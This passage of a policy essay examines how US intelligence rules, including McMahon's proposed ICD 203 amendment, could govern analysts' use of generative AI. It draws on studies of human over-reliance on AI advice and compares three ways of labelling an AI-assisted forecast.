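ICD 203 has no rule on AI, and ICD 505, the directive on AI, leaves analytic bias to ICD 203. McMahon's proposed amendment would add a paragraph to ICD 203's standard on objectivity. Under it, analysts who use generative AI to inform a judgment "must rely on their own, independent judgment" when they write the assessment, and must be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The paragraph covers only judgments because agencies already use AI to search and sort so much data that analysts could not list every use.

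This rule might well have stopped the report on the ship. The analyst would have had to explain why the manifest indicated nuclear components, and might have discovered that it didn't. But the rule has a weakness, which McMahon partly acknowledges: an analyst's own view becomes hard to separate from what the tool suggested. A careless analyst could also satisfy the rule by asking the model for an explanation and repeating it. McMahon wants agencies to choose tools whose explanations correctly reflect how they produced their output, a principle from the US standards institute NIST. Zhou's results suggest that most current models would not meet this standard.

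The proposed paragraph also does not tell the reader about AI's role. For that, McMahon points to the first tradecraft standard, which requires analysts to describe the quality of their "sources, data, and methodologies". "Methodologies" could include a note on how AI was used, like those that some universities ask students to add to their essays. But analysts may not know how others used AI in the material they receive. Someone who cited the ship report in a later assessment might not have known that a chatbot was involved. A mark that the software adds and that stays with the text would be more reliable than a note that depends on what each analyst knows.

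In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that barred agencies from disseminating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise this. The word "solely" left a large gap, because an analyst who chose the question and corrected a date could argue that the analysis was partly human. The analyst in the ship case could have argued this.

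The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which the Trump administration has since revoked. The senators criticised the revocation in their letter. IANS does not give the date of the revocation, so it is unclear whether the warning rule still applied when the report on the ship circulated. The rule has presumably lapsed, unless a later order restored it.

Other US rules address the problem less directly. ICD 206, the directive on sourcing, requires analysts to cite the reporting behind a product. A citation to a chatbot would identify the source of a sentence but give readers no reason to believe it. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable and reliable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgment. These principles are so general that an analyst who approved a draft after a quick look could claim to have followed them.

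*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute study commissioned by British intelligence bodies, recommended guidance on communicating the uncertainty that AI adds to an assessment, with technical detail layered so that ministers need not read all of it. It also proposed optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions that rest on such assessments, and formal accreditation of the AI systems that analysts use.

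Accreditation would move part of the responsibility away from analysts, who cannot test a model's calibration on their own. But it certifies how a system performs in general. Even an accredited chatbot could have misidentified the ship's cargo, so someone would still have had to check that claim.

McMahon also suggests that agencies imagine such failures before they happen. One panel would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would work out how the tool could mislead them. Agencies could now start from a real scenario, the ship case.

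### Do reviewers catch a model's errors?

Making a person responsible for a draft improves it only if the person notices when the model is wrong. McMahon cites two experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of them with colleagues, that give reason to doubt people will notice.

In the 2023 experiment, researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4. The right answer depended partly on details in interview notes, although the spreadsheet appeared to contain everything needed. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those who used GPT-4. In the 2022 experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with the help of algorithms of varying quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm were less accurate than those with the worse one. They put in less effort and were more likely to accept its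 recommendation automatically.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI system's errors, but less than one might hope. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
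|---|---|---|
| little | 80% | 20% |
| moderate | 81% | 25% |
| extensive | 82% | 46% |

None of these people were intelligence analysts. A radiologist reading an image also has less to go on than an analyst who can open the cited report. And GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones would make fewer mistakes on the consultants' problem. But if reviewers relax as models improve, as the recruiters did, part of the gain disappears. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 100 of 1,000 drafts, and alert reviewers catch 60 and miss 40. A better model makes only 40 errors, but its reviewers have learned to trust it, so they catch 4 and miss 36. The approved assessments are slightly more accurate, but the analysts approving them catch only 10% of the errors, down from 60%.

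In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI system's advice, including having them answer before they saw it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the system did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants most disliked the methods that worked best, so analysts under time pressure would probably skip such a step unless the software enforced it.

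Review can also make a good estimate worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. This is a serious problem for McMahon's amendment. If a model's well-founded estimate is 80% and an analyst relying on independent judgment lowers it to 60%, this adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. The best forecasting systems now roughly match expert humans on public questions, so agencies may soon face this problem on some subjects.

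An agency would then want a person to answer for a number that they should mostly leave unchanged. Weather services already work roughly this way. A meteorologist can't recompute a weather model's output, but can answer for choosing the model, knowing its record and noticing a broken sensor. An analyst could similarly answer for how the question was framed, which reports went into the file and whether the assumptions are plausible, and could cite the system's record to justify the number. A claim about a ship's cargo is different, because a good forecasting record can't replace checking the manifest.

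### Three labels for one forecast

The mountain road forecast shows what an official would learn from each way of labelling AI's contribution. Suppose an analyst reads the file and estimates a 60% chance that the rebels will close the road. The analyst then reads a model's draft, which gives 80%, and settles on 75%.

The agency could publish the judgment under the analyst's name alone:

"We assess that the rebels are likely to close the road this week (about 75%)."

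The official gets one figure and one person to call, and the analyst has a personal reason to be careful. Given a figure of 75%, the official pays for the detour without knowing that, on the analyst's first estimate, they would have sent the convoy over the mountain. If the analyst moved to 75% out of deference to the draft, the model's estimate in effect determined the route. The studies of consultants and radiologists suggest that such deference is common, and this label would not reveal it.

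The agency could instead attribute the judgment to the model:

"An AI system estimates an 80% chance that the rebels will close the road this week. No analyst has reviewed this estimate."

This label accurately states where the figure came from. It would be more useful if the agency added how often events happened when the system gave them about 80%. But the official has nobody to ask whether the driver in report 4 is reliable. Readers may also ignore the warning. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. An official with a convoy at stake might pay more attention, but the experiment gives no reason to rely on the label alone.

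Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that participants in 13 experiments trusted people less when those people disclosed that they had used AI. An analyst who expects that reaction has a motive to leave off the AI label, which is another reason to have software add it.

The third possibility is to show both estimates:

"The rebels are likely to close the road this week (about 75%). Before seeing the AI draft, the analyst put the chance at 60%. The AI system put it at 80%. The analyst raised the estimate because the draft cited a report the analyst had overlooked, which described fuel deliveries to the pass."

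The official can now see that the choice of route depends on the fuel report, and can ask about it. If the analyst had instead written in the last sentence that the draft offered no new evidence, the official would have good reason to ask why the estimate changed. This version also best fits the evidence on review, because the analyst has to commit to a number before seeing the model's.

It also gives the agency three estimates to score. If the rebels close the road, the squared errors are 0.16 for the analyst's first estimate, 0.04 for the model's and about 0.06 for the published one. One event is too few to judge by, but several hundred would show whether the analysts' changes improve the model's estimates. If the changes don't help, the analysts could stop adjusting the numbers and spend the time checking sources.

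The main drawback is that analysts have to form their own view first, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. An agency could limit the procedure to key judgments and a random sample of the rest, and use software that withholds the draft until the analyst enters a number. The two estimates would not be fully independent if the analyst had used a chatbot to search the file. Extra figures can also burden a busy reader, as Obama's complaint about the estimates on bin Laden's compound suggests, so the agency could put the published figure in the text and the other two in a note.

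In the case of the Chinese ship, the reader needed to know whether anyone had checked the cargo, so two probabilities would have been less useful. A label for such a claim could have one line for how the agency got the identification and another for who compared it with the manifest, and when. The software could fill in the first line, but an analyst who had never opened the manifest would have to leave the second blank or falsify it.
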